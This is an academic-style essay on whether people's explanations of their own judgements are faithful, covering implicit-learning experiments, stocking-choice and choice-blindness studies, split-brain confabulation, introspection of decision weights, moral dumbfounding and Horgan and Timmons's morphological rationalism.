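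Evidence of privileged access has to come from comparing a system's self-reports with outsiders' reports about it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. But in their experiments, closely related models described a model's internal features about as well as the model itself did, while a model from another family did worse. Some of the advantage may therefore come from resembling the model rather than from privileged access to it.

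Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report accurately when the real influence on a judgement is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurately when it is not. When Ana cites her neighbour's driving habits to explain her judgement, she names a cause that anyone would guess, so a correct answer is weak evidence that she has special access to her own reasoning. A better test would influence people's judgements through an implausible cause and then ask them for their reasons.

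## Experiments on what people can report

An experimenter who controls what people learn, or what influences their choices, can check their reports against the facts. In some experiments, people learn a pattern and use it but cannot state it. In others, they explain a choice by citing things that had little or nothing to do with it. A factor missing from a report is a candidate for morphological content, and so bears directly on Horgan's claim, only if it is information in the person's standing structure. It may instead be a passing state that the person fails to mention, or an influence with no relevant content, like the mood that affected Professor Moody's grades.

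### Letter strings and a sugar factory

The psychologist Arthur Reber published the classic experiment on unstated knowledge in 1967. He used strings of letters from an artificial grammar, which is a diagram of points and arrows with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a grammatical string. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, give MVT, MTTV and VXVRXR as examples from one such grammar. Reber had people memorise some grammatical strings and then asked them which of 44 new strings fitted the rules. They got 79% right, compared with the 50% expected by chance, but could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had worked them out unconsciously.

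Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found a similar gap in people who were learning to control a simulated system. Their best-known simulation is a sugar factory. The player sets the size of the workforce each month and tries to keep output at a target of 9, on a scale on which workforce and output both run from 1 to 12. The program calculates

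new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1

Suppose the last output was 6 and the player wants 9. If she sets the workforce to 9, output rises to 12 (ignoring the random part). If she keeps it at 9, output falls back to 6 and continues to alternate between 12 and 6. She does better with a workforce halfway between the last output and the target. A workforce of 7 or 8 gives an output of 8 or 10, respectively.

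In another of their tasks, the computer plays a person whose attitude ranges from very unfriendly to loving, and the subject tries to make it friendly by choosing her own attitude. Its reply depends on her choice and its previous attitude. Subjects controlled it better in their second thirty attempts than in their first thirty, but they did no better on a questionnaire about how it worked. When Berry and Broadbent explained to another group how its replies were determined, that group answered the questions better but controlled the computer no better.

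What people learn in such tasks lasts from one trial to the next, so it may well be stored in standing structure. It is morphological only if nothing represents it explicitly while the person judges a string or sets a workforce. If the person can't state it afterwards, that doesn't show whether it was explicitly represented during the task.

### Asking for what people actually learned

Shanks and St. John doubt that such experiments show unconscious learning. They set two requirements for any test of what people can report.

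Their information criterion requires the test to ask for the information that actually improved performance. In the 1950s, experimenters asked people to say whatever words came to mind and murmured "umhmm" after each plural noun. People produced more and more plurals but could not say what the experimenter was rewarding. In 1961, Don Dulany showed that they believed the murmur rewarded them for continuing to name the same kind of thing. Someone who heard it after "emeralds" went on to "rubies", another plural. She knew what she was doing, but the experimenters had counted her belief as wrong and classed her as unaware.

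The sensitivity criterion requires the test of awareness to detect as much conscious knowledge as the performance test does. An open question gives people few cues for remembering, whereas the task provides all the cues that were present when they learned. Shanks and St. John therefore want the two tests to be as alike as possible except for the instructions.

They apply this to experiments in which people press one of four keys as a signal appears in one of four places. The signals follow a repeating sequence, and people get faster even if they say afterwards that they noticed no sequence. When Shanks and colleagues asked such people to predict the next place, they got an average of 5.7 of the first ten trials right, compared with 2.7 for people without training. The interview had missed knowledge that they could use deliberately. Asking people during the learning doesn't solve this, because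 the questions draw their attention to the pattern. In one study of learned likes and dislikes, people seemed aware of 18% of the pairings on a later test, but of 77% if they had also answered questions during the learning.

Reber's finding may need a different interpretation, because people in grammar experiments seem to learn mainly which letters go together. Emile Servan-Schreiber and John Anderson trained people on strings split into pieces by gaps, such as T PPP TX VS. They then put the pieces in an order the grammar didn't allow, as in PPPTXTVS. People accepted as grammatical 70% of the grammatical strings they had already seen, half of the rearranged strings, and only 26% of strings whose pieces themselves broke the grammar.

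Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau tested whether people were aware of such fragments by asking them how familiar single pairs of letters were. Only 3 of the 25 old pairs seemed less familiar than any new pair. People also mention pairs without prompting. In a later experiment by Reber and a colleague, participants gave reasons for 821 of 2,000 judgements, and the most common reason concerned a pair of letters, especially the opening pair. Shanks and St. John conclude that people fail to report the rules because they have not learned them, but can report what they did learn.

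The same objection applies to the sugar factory. A player might learn to set the workforce to 7 after an output of 6, and similar responses for other outputs, without learning the formula. A questionnaire about the formula would not detect this knowledge. *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers a further explanation of why people who control such systems well sometimes answer questions about them badly. Good players keep the system near its target, so they see fewer of its other states and have less experience to draw on when asked about them. This explanation does not require a second, unconscious way of learning.

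### What is left of unconscious learning

Shanks and St. John found no research area where unconscious learning had been satisfactorily established. Their verdict depends partly on what they count as a report. In one experiment, Zoltan Dienes and colleagues showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. The answers showed enough knowledge to account for the same people's judgements about whole strings. Reber and colleagues had already objected to tests of this kind, because a person might choose the right letter through knowledge she is unaware of. Shanks and St. John reply that without such tests nobody could ever meet the sensitivity criterion. That is a real difficulty for experimenters, but it doesn't refute Reber's objection, because a person who picks the right letter on a hunch has used knowledge that she can't cite as her reason.

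Some findings meet both demands better. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment in which ten grammar learners classified 65% of strings correctly when they said they were literally guessing. This result doesn't depend on their describing any rule, so it avoids the problem of asking for the wrong information. But ten people is a very small sample, and someone with a faint hunch might still call it a guess.

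Gerry Altmann and colleagues had people observe letter strings and then judge sequences of tones that followed the same grammar, with a tone in place of each letter. People did better than chance, although the gain was only about five percentage points, so they must have learned something more abstract than which letters go together. Shanks and St. John accept this but suspect that people learned something simple, such as that the first two symbols are never the same, and could have reported it if asked.

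More recently, *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes* described the existence of abstract implicit knowledge as still controversial. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* gives one reason. In grammars like Reber's, the permitted pairs and triples of letters capture most of the structure, so it is hard to tell people who know them from people who know the rules. Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning*, point out that the usual test invites conscious reflection by asking whether a string is grammatical. Three experiments in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* measured reaction times instead and found no learning of the grammar, either because people had learned very little or because the measure was too weak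 to detect it.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) think that sceptics such as Shanks apply the wrong standard of evidence. They argue that the mind's organisation makes gaps likely between using information and reporting it. This is reasonable, since nobody would expect every process in the brain to be connected to speech. But we can't identify any particular gap from this general expectation.

Shanks and St. John ask whether people are aware of the information, not what form it takes. People may recognise letter pairs when asked without representing them explicitly while judging a whole string, so a result that fails as evidence of unconscious learning can still be a case of morphological content.

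Computer models don't settle whether people represent the pairs explicitly. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson's program stores pieces of strings as separate items and uses them to judge new strings, and it performs at the level of trained people, with a correlation of 0.935. Models with distributed memories, which spread what they learn over many connections, also fit people's judgements well. Even if human brains work like the distributed models, the knowledge, like the chick sexer's skill, is hardly holistic, because very little else a person believes affects whether MTTV looks right to her.

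### Explaining a choice between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson looked for factors that affected people's choices but that people left out when explaining them. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone said no. A study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also showed a preference for items on the right. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people with the smell of the garments.

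They suggested that shoppers hold off from choosing what they see first. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position itself may not have affected the choice, because people may have evaluated the stockings one after another from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each new pair with her favourite so far, finds no difference, and keeps or switches as if by tossing a coin. She picks the rightmost pair half the time, because it has to win only one toss, and the leftmost one time in eight, because it has to win three. She therefore picks the rightmost pair four times as often as the leftmost, even though she doesn't use position to decide between pairs.

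If shoppers did this, they were right to deny favouring the right-hand side. Position would still have affected their choice through the order in which they looked, and anyone who claimed that her pair was better made would still have been wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) extends the defence of introspection by arguing that sceptics look for knowledge of what caused the decision process, when introspection should tell us about the process itself. This may succeed as a defence of introspection, but it doesn't make a self-report faithful if the listener wants to know what produced the choice.

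On any of these readings, the study is of little use for understanding morphological content, because a pair's position is no evidence of its quality. The position was an influence with no relevant content, whether it worked through a shopping habit or through the order of inspection.

Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with word pairs shows how hard it can be to establish that any one person's report is false. They had 81 students memorise pairs such as "ocean–moon", and later asked them questions such as to name a detergent. The pairs were meant to make certain answers more likely, such as "Tide" for the detergent. On average they doubled the frequency of these answers, from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students almost never cited the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway,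 the pair made no difference to about half of those who gave it, and a student who said she named Tide because her mother used it may have been right. The students had stored the pairs in memory and nearly all could recall them, but a pair was not evidence for the answer. A temporary state left by the pair may have influenced them instead.

A much older experiment gives stronger evidence of error. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint Maier had shown to be useless. All of them said that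 the twirling had helped and that the swinging had not. Their reports omitted what they had just seen, a passing state, and gave a plausible substitute instead.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They added that they had been bad at finding them, since their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than people's reports. Their results therefore show that such errors are possible and sometimes common, but we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

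### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People often gave reasons for the choice they had not made, an effect that Johansson and Hall call choice blindness.

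How blind people were to the swaps depends on what counts as noticing. In the original study, people objected at once to 13% of the swaps. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version in which 32 people in Singapore objected at once to 16.9%. But 12 of the 32 noticed at least one swap at the time, and another 12 mentioned something of the kind when the experimenters later asked about problems, so three quarters had noticed something.

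The detection rate also varies with the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected about 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of the changes experimenters made to their ratings of how sympathetic someone seemed. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) let people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents before asking them to taste or smell their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

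*Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues that many participants notice the swap. It distinguishes noticing from reporting, and uses pupil size to look for detection that participants don't report. Someone who notices and politely plays along is not confabulating. Others may accept the wrong face because they only vaguely remember the one they chose. The effect has replicated well, but the early rates probably overstate how many people sincerely defend the wrong choice.

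When somebody explains why she chose a face she actually rejected, we know that her explanation is wrong if it cites a feature that only the rejected face had. We still don't know what produced her original choice, because the experiment changes only what comes after it. It may have been information in her standing structure about faces she finds attractive, or a passing thought that she has since forgotten. The swap influences her explanation but has no content that could have supported the choice. Choice blindness therefore shows that people can produce reasons without remembering the ones they had, but it doesn't show what form the original ones took.

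### The shovel and the chicken shed

The clearest case of explanation without knowledge comes from a rare group of patients whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech and receives what appears on the right of the visual field, while the right half receives what appears on the left. Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues were therefore able to show a patient something that did not reach the half of his brain that controlled speech.

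In 1978, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a teenager known as P.S. They showed his left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, then asked him to pick matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga inferred that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that makes up a sensible explanation from whatever information it receives.

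The experimenters knew that the snow explained the choice of the shovel, so they could tell that the story about the shed was wrong. But the evidence comes from striking episodes in a handful of patients with long histories of epilepsy, and it can't be used to estimate how often other people give such false explanations. The division between the hemispheres is also less simple than these episodes suggest. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two such patients. Both could say whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and could answer equally well with either hand, but they could not compare objects on opposite sides.

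On Gazzaniga's account, the factor missing from P.S.'s report was a passing state, the information that there was snow. His right hemisphere represented the snowy scene explicitly, but the representation could not reach speech because the surgeon had cut the route, as if someone had disconnected the clinic machine's printing part from its input line. P.S.'s knowledge about snow and shovels was part of his standing structure, but he could have stated it at any time.

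### How well people know what matters to them

All these experiments were designed to find failures of self-report. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, instead measured how accurately people describe ordinary choices. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, using a table that listed nine features of each option, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much each feature had mattered to them.

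The researchers compared these ratings with decision weights, which they estimated from the choices. A decision weight measures how much a feature influences a person's choices. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. One home scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value to her is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715. Another scores 0.5 and 1.0, for a value of 0.575, so she picks the first. With equal weights of 1, the totals would have been 1.1 and 1.5, and she would have picked the second.

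The weights alone don't determine a choice, so the researchers also had to find out how each person combined them. Their models allowed for a full weighted sum and three shortcuts, which people could use together: going by a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature they considered, and noting only which option was better on each feature. Only 40% of people used the full sum. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed everybody did, so they probably marked some accurate reports as wrong.

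The table gives the average correlation between each person's ratings and her estimated weights. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports of their own weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
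| Observers' reports of those people's weights | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People who guessed would have described the method correctly one time in six. About half the people in the home studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stay high when those people are excluded. The correlations were also higher than decision scientists expected. Morris and colleagues asked 147 of them to predict the average correlation for homes, and the mean prediction was 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three of them made. Their mean prediction for how often people would describe the method correctly was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

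Morris and colleagues used observers to test Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves by general theories that an outsider could apply just as well. Each observer saw all the choices of one person and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The choosers had no such incentive, yet they described the weights more accurately and were more likely to get the whole method right (the observers' correlations in the table are derived from the differences that Morris and colleagues report). The choosers must have had some information that the observers lacked. Two results count against the explanation that this was private knowledge of their own tastes, as when somebody from Manhattan knows that she minds small flats less than most people do. Observers who resembled the chooser in age, race and other such respects were no more accurate, and people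 with more experience of choosing homes or films did not describe their choices better. Morris and colleagues take this as support for introspection, though they say it doesn't rule out other explanations.

People may have consulted their preferences again instead of remembering how they had chosen. A woman can imagine two homes that differ only in their kitchens and notice how strongly she prefers one, much as the clinic's machine can run its unit on an imaginary patient. In the later studies, the researchers asked people to imagine such pairs to establish whether they preferred more or less of a feature. If she judged a feature's importance the same way, she would do so more accurately than the observers, even without having observed how she made her choices. Her report could still be faithful, because the preference she consulted would be the one that had produced those choices.

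Whether this bears on morphological content depends on where the decision weights were held. A person who decides at the start to go by price may keep that decision in mind throughout, in which case she is reporting a passing state. A person who balances nine features may rely on lasting preferences that shape each choice without her representing their strength. Her decision weights would then be information in standing structure, and her accurate rating would show that such information can become reportable afterwards. The weights would still not count as morphological content, because they aren't evidence for a belief, and because in these models each feature counts for the same amount whatever the others are.

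People varied widely, from near-perfect accuracy to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves introspective did no better. The setting also made accurate reports easier, because the researchers had told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and a table that lists nine features makes it easy to think about them separately. Researchers have since adapted this kind of test to language models, but nobody yet knows how well the results for people carry over to choices in a real flat or a real shop. Participants also didn't have to discover an influence that was missing from the list, as the people who chose the rightmost stockings would have had to. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by using subtle visual cues to change how much a feature counts, and then asking people whether anything about how they chose had changed.

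## Are reasons given afterwards invented or made explicit?

Nisbett and Wilson drew their conclusions largely from small matters such as stockings and detergents. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) extended these conclusions to moral judgement. He argues that people usually reach a moral verdict first and look for reasons afterwards, so the reasons they give did not produce the verdict. Horgan and Timmons think that the reasons were already in the person's standing structure and helped to produce the verdict, and that she makes them explicit when someone asks. Both sides accept that she may not have thought of the reasons beforehand, but they disagree about whether she is reporting them faithfully or confabulating.

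### Verdict first, reasons afterwards

In Haidt's theory, social intuitionism, a moral intuition is a moral verdict that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval. The person is unaware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning is deliberate and takes effort, and the person knows she is doing it.

Psychologists had long assumed that reasoning produces moral judgements. Lawrence Kohlberg, for example, asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and ranked their answers by how sophisticated their thinking was. Haidt thinks that such interviews mostly collect justifications. In his view, someone who hears about an act feels at once that it is wrong, and if she has to explain why, she argues like a lawyer with a case to win, although she thinks she is a judge looking for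 the truth. The theory is "social" because Haidt thinks moral arguments mainly affect other people, by triggering new intuitions in them. He thinks people only rarely reason their way to a verdict alone. He doesn't recommend judging by intuition, which he says can have disastrous results in public policy.

If people can't observe how they reached a verdict, they must get their reasons from somewhere else. Haidt suggests that each culture supplies a stock of acceptable reasons for praise and blame, such as "unprovoked harm is bad", and that people pick one that suits their verdict. Some of his better evidence comes from children. A young child may say that hitting is wrong "because she'll get punished". If that reason produced the verdict, the child should think hitting is fine when nobody punishes it. But the psychologist Elliot Turiel found that young children call hitting wrong whether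 or not anyone punishes it, so the stated reason doesn't account for the verdict. The child may still have had a reason, because they may have responded to the fact that hitting hurts without saying so.

Haidt also relies on a study in which he and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating one's dead pet dog. Most people said nobody was hurt, but they usually called the acts wrong anyway. Whether they said watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than what they said about harm. This is only a correlation, and people may dislike watching an act because they already think it is wrong. Haidt raises the same objection to Turiel's finding that people who condemn abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception. He points out that the condemnation may have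 come first.

### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known story concerns Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and feel closer afterwards, but they decide not to do it again and keep it secret. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the siblings will suffer emotionally, although the story rules this out. In the end, many say they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is.

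In *Moral dumbfounding*, a report from the psychology department at Lund University, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) studied this reaction in 30 people. The report never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but the lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding* quote its method at length. Besides the story of Julie and Mark, the participants heard about a laboratory worker who cooks and eats a piece of a corpse donated for research. The experimenters also asked them to drink juice after dipping a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sell their souls for two dollars by signing a paper marked as not binding. Heinz's dilemma was the control, because the experimenters expected it to encourage reasoning.

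After each answer, an experimenter argued against it. If someone condemned Julie and Mark, he replied that no harm was done and that disgust doesn't make an act wrong. Participants then rated how confused, irritated and confident they were, and how much they had relied on reasoning or gut feeling. They said things like "It's just wrong to do that!" least often about Heinz and significantly more often about Julie and Mark. They also admitted more often that they couldn't put into words why the siblings' act was wrong. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of participants accepted the act at first and 32% did by the end.

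That leaves 68% who still condemned it. Björklund and Haidt's term "moral dumbfounding" means holding on to a judgement stubbornly and with puzzlement, without supporting reasons. The 68% must be too high an estimate of dumbfounding, because it includes everyone who kept their verdict, even if they weren't puzzled or still had a reason they had stopped defending.

Royzman and colleagues think that most people had such reasons. They asked 24 students how believable the story's assurances were, and the students largely accepted that the siblings would keep their secret but tended not to believe that the act was harmless. A participant in the original study may have had the same doubt and dropped it out of politeness once the experimenter told her there was no harm. She may also have thought that incest is wrong whatever its consequences, but assumed that the experimenter wanted a different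 kind of answer. In a second study, the researchers led people who had reasons that the counterarguments didn't address to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding. These people later took back their admission that they had no reasons.

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues took into account people's beliefs about harm and the moral standards they accepted. *Moral Dumbfounding* reports that 14 people had no supporting reason on this stricter count. Three of them disapproved of the act, and only one (1.9% of the sample) did so in the stubborn and puzzled way that the definition requires.

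This figure may be too low. Agreeing on a questionnaire that incest violates a norm doesn't show that the norm produced the person's verdict. The agreement is another self-report, and Haidt would say that she is picking a reason from the usual stock. The study also had no comparison with the Heinz dilemma, so it doesn't show whether people find it harder to give reasons about incest than about theft.

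A team led by Cillian McHugh restored the comparison in 2017. In its first study, incest and cannibalism clearly dumbfounded people more often than the Heinz dilemma or a dilemma about a runaway trolley did. Later online studies gave weaker evidence of this difference, according to the notes to *Moral Dumbfounding*.

A comparison across cultures raises doubts about the measure. In samples from India and from the Middle East and North Africa, dumbfounding was most common when people condemned pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Anyone who condemns this has an obvious reason, since the push kills him. If such people count as dumbfounded, the measure partly records that they couldn't answer an argument for pushing him.

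Even when someone is genuinely dumbfounded, her verdict may still be responsive to reasons. What she knows about families may be built into her standing structure, and a sentence in a story may not be able to override it, just as a written notice about an epidemic could not reset the clinic unit's bias. She would then condemn Julie and Mark because of information that is usually good evidence of harm, and have no answer when the experimenter pointed out that it didn't apply.

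### The professor on the stairs

Horgan and Timmons introduced their alternative in 2007 as "morphological rationalism" and later renamed it "chromatic rationalism". They hold that the standing structure of a typical person's mind embodies moral principles, which operate automatically when she forms a moral judgment. The view is rationalist because reasons help to produce the judgment, even if she does no conscious reasoning.

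Their main example is a professor called Nicholas. On the first day of exam week, he is leaving his office to spend the afternoon in the library finishing an article. It is due tomorrow, and the editors have already given him an extra month. Then he sees Tom, a struggling student from his logic class, coming up the stairs. The logic exam is also tomorrow. Tom hasn't noticed him, so Nicholas could slip away. He hesitates for an instant, then goes back and unlocks his office. He thinks helping Tom is the best thing to do, although he isn't obliged to.

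Nicholas knows a lot that bears on this decision. Tom needs at least a C to graduate, has barely been managing one, and has a job lined up that requires a degree. He has missed several special appointments and ignored the extra office hours last week, but he is immature, not manipulative. Another delay will annoy the editors, but a day or two won't cause them much trouble, and they will probably still print the article. Hardly any of this crosses Nicholas's mind before he turns round.

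Horgan and Timmons expect that, if asked for a principle, he would say roughly that when a student's future probably depends on a favour, it is better, other things being equal, to do it even if that means breaking a much less important commitment. He would say that this principle was his reason for turning back and that it made a difference to what he did, but he would deny that he had consciously rehearsed it.

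The phrase "other things being equal" matters because Horgan and Timmons think that no list could include every exception to a moral principle. For instance, if a colleague's job depended on the article, Nicholas should probably go to the library. He therefore needs background knowledge to recognise when the principle applies, which makes its use holistic, unlike the clinic unit's use of the base rate.

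Horgan and Timmons accept that sympathy for Tom, and perhaps the prospect of feeling guilty, may have triggered the decision. But they think such feelings respond to reasons. Nicholas would presumably feel less sympathy for a student who was manipulating him. They contrast this with intuitionism, which they say would explain his change of mind by a gut reaction that does not respond to reasons.

This makes Haidt's theory sound cruder than it is. He counts intuition as a kind of cognition, and an intuition that responded to Tom's whole situation would fit his definition. His central claim, that conscious reasoning rarely causes moral verdicts, is true of Nicholas. The remaining dispute is whether Nicholas's intuition responded to the same facts he cites later. The philosopher Christian Miller, who finds morphological rationalism more plausible, notes that Haidt and Björklund seem to have anticipated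 a very similar view but quickly dismissed it.

Nicholas's answers are not evidence for either side, because Horgan and Timmons made them up. They defend using such cases by comparing themselves to linguists, who judge whether a sentence sounds grammatical and let others check that judgment against their own reactions. This is a reasonable way to find out how a sentence sounds or how a decision feels, but a poor way to find out what caused the decision. Horgan and Timmons themselves say that people judge their current experience well but sometimes confabulate about their past actions, and Nicholas's claim about the principle concerns a past action.

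They also argue that giving reasons doesn't conflict with the experience of judging, since Nicholas would not be surprised by his own explanation. But people who defended a photograph they had rejected often found their explanations natural too.

### What would tell the accounts apart

The table compares what we should expect if Nicholas makes explicit the reasons that moved him with what we should expect if he invents reasons afterwards.

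| Question or test | He makes his reasons explicit | He invents his reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a principle explains his decision | He says yes, and it does | He says yes, but it does not |
| Ask whether he thought of it beforehand | He says no | He may say yes, because people tend to believe that reasoning produced their verdicts |
| Ask what he would have done if Tom were manipulative | His answer predicts what he would do | His answer is a poor guide to what he would do |
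| Change a fact he cites, but not how Tom looks or behaves | His decision tends to change | His decision tends to stay the same |
| Tell him a new fact in Tom's favour afterwards | He does not cite it as his reason | He may cite it as his reason |

Questions alone are a weak test, since a fluent confabulator could give every answer that Horgan and Timmons expect. A better test would vary the facts people learn before they decide. An experimenter could teach participants about imaginary students, wait a few days, and then ask them to decide quickly whether to help each one. Some participants would have learned that one student, Tom, needs the course to graduate, and others that he does not. If the participants who cite his graduation are also the ones whose decisions depend on it, their reports are probably faithful.

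Telling people something new after they decide would test for invention more directly. If Nicholas learns about Tom's job only that evening, the job can't have been his reason for turning back. If he still cites it, he is confabulating or has forgotten when he learned it.

Neither experiment would show that the reasons were implicit when they affected the decision. A brief, unconscious representation of Tom's need to graduate could affect the decision in the same way as morphological content. So the experiments could refute the charge of confabulation without establishing Horgan and Timmons's account of how the reasons worked.

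Distracting people is a less useful test. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Björklund wrote in 2008 that a distracting task made dumbfounding more common without changing people's verdicts. McHugh's team later found that such tasks reduce reasoning in general, but found no evidence either way for the Julie and Mark scenario. Even if the original result holds, both accounts can explain it, because reaching a verdict takes little attention and putting reasons into words takes more, whether the person is inventing them or making them explicit.

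Experiments suggest that people sometimes invent reasons afterwards and sometimes make explicit the reasons they already had. The child who cites punishment gives a reason that his other judgements contradict. But people judge apparently harmless taboo violations more harshly when someone points out harm that could have occurred, so an adult who says "they could have hurt each other" may be citing something that affects such judgements.

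### Light from outside the picture

Even if Nicholas's principle did help to turn him round, we still need to explain how he can state it afterwards. Miller mentions the suggestion that people first learn such principles explicitly and then make them automatic through practice. In that case, the principle Nicholas states might be a separate copy of the one that influenced him. The two could come to differ, just as a child's description of how she draws a house can come to differ from the routine that guides her hand.

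Horgan and his colleagues propose another link, chromatic illumination. Potrč (2023), in *Barvna osvetlitev* ("Chromatic Illumination"), explains the metaphor with Toulouse-Lautrec's painting *At the Moulin Rouge*, in which lamps outside the frame colour the people in the café. Similarly, background information that a person is not consciously representing may affect how her conscious thoughts seem to her.

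Horgan and Potrč argued for this in 2010 from two claims. The first is that much justified belief depends on morphological content. The second, which they call experiential evidentialism, is that the character of a person's conscious experience fully determines whether her beliefs are justified. These claims seem to conflict because morphological content is not explicit in consciousness. Horgan and Potrč conclude that this content must affect experience in another way, so that a person implicitly appreciates information without representing it.

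The conclusion depends on experiential evidentialism. Many philosophers hold instead that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whatever that process feels like. They can accept that Ana's background knowledge justifies her belief about her neighbour without supposing that it affects what her experience is like. The argument gives experiential evidentialists a reason to believe that illumination occurs, but it isn't independent evidence that it does.

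Potrč fits illumination into the picture of the mind as an iceberg. Conscious thoughts are above the water. Just below it are contents he calls non-conscious, which serve as reasons and colour the conscious thoughts. Deeper still are unconscious contents, which act only as causes and whose effects seem to come from nowhere. If this were right, people could tell their reasons from other influences by how each feels. But an influence that is not a reason can feel sensible to the person it affects. The shoppers' preference for the stockings on the right did not seem to them to come from nowhere, and Professor Moody's harsh grades would not seem that way to him either.

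Potrč's own examples don't fit the layers neatly either. In one, a young man means to offer to accompany a woman (*begleiten* in German) but produces a mixture of this word and *beleidigen*, "to insult". Potrč treats the slip as a case of chromatic illumination, but he attributes it to thoughts in the man's unconscious background, which on his account should act only as causes.

For illumination to help people give reasons, it must also have effects. Henderson and colleagues argued in 2022 that illuminated experience can coherently be a cause of later thought and behaviour, and very plausibly is one in humans. Their argument relies on supervenience. Mental features supervene on physical ones if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Suppose Ana and a stranger both think "there's a car in the drive", but only Ana knows whose it is and what it means. If their experiences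 differ, their brains must differ too, and that difference can affect what each of them thinks and says next.

The objection that the brain state, not the experience, has the effects applies to every conscious thought, so it gives no special reason to doubt illumination. A more specific difficulty is that Ana's standing structure might produce her later answers directly, whether or not it also coloured her experience. So even if illumination can have effects, her answers may not be among them.

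### An effect on experience, or only an ability to answer?

As with the trumpet joke, a person's ready answers mainly show that she has the information. The clinic's machine could run its unit on an imaginary patient and print the base rate, but nobody would infer from this that the base rate had affected an earlier diagnosis. To show that background information affects experience, we need evidence that doesn't depend on later answers.

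Potrč describes a picture of a pocket knife with nothing but corkscrews, labelled "French army knife". Someone who knows about Swiss army knives and the stereotype about the French and wine will probably get the joke at once, while someone who doesn't will be baffled. Their experiences clearly differ, but the difference might consist only of amusement and a sense of having understood, which would be much the same for any joke. From a feeling of that kind, a person could know that she had reasons without knowing what they were. Chromatic illumination would support faithful reports only if the colouring were specific enough to indicate which information was influencing her.

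Horgan and Potrč also discuss part of a brain in a vat that is conscious for only a moment and lacks the structures it would need to answer questions. They allow that its experience could have implicit content, roughly because a being of the kind it seems to itself to be would have those structures. So on their view, illumination doesn't consist in the ability to answer. But this makes the claim hard to test, since we could never question such a brain.

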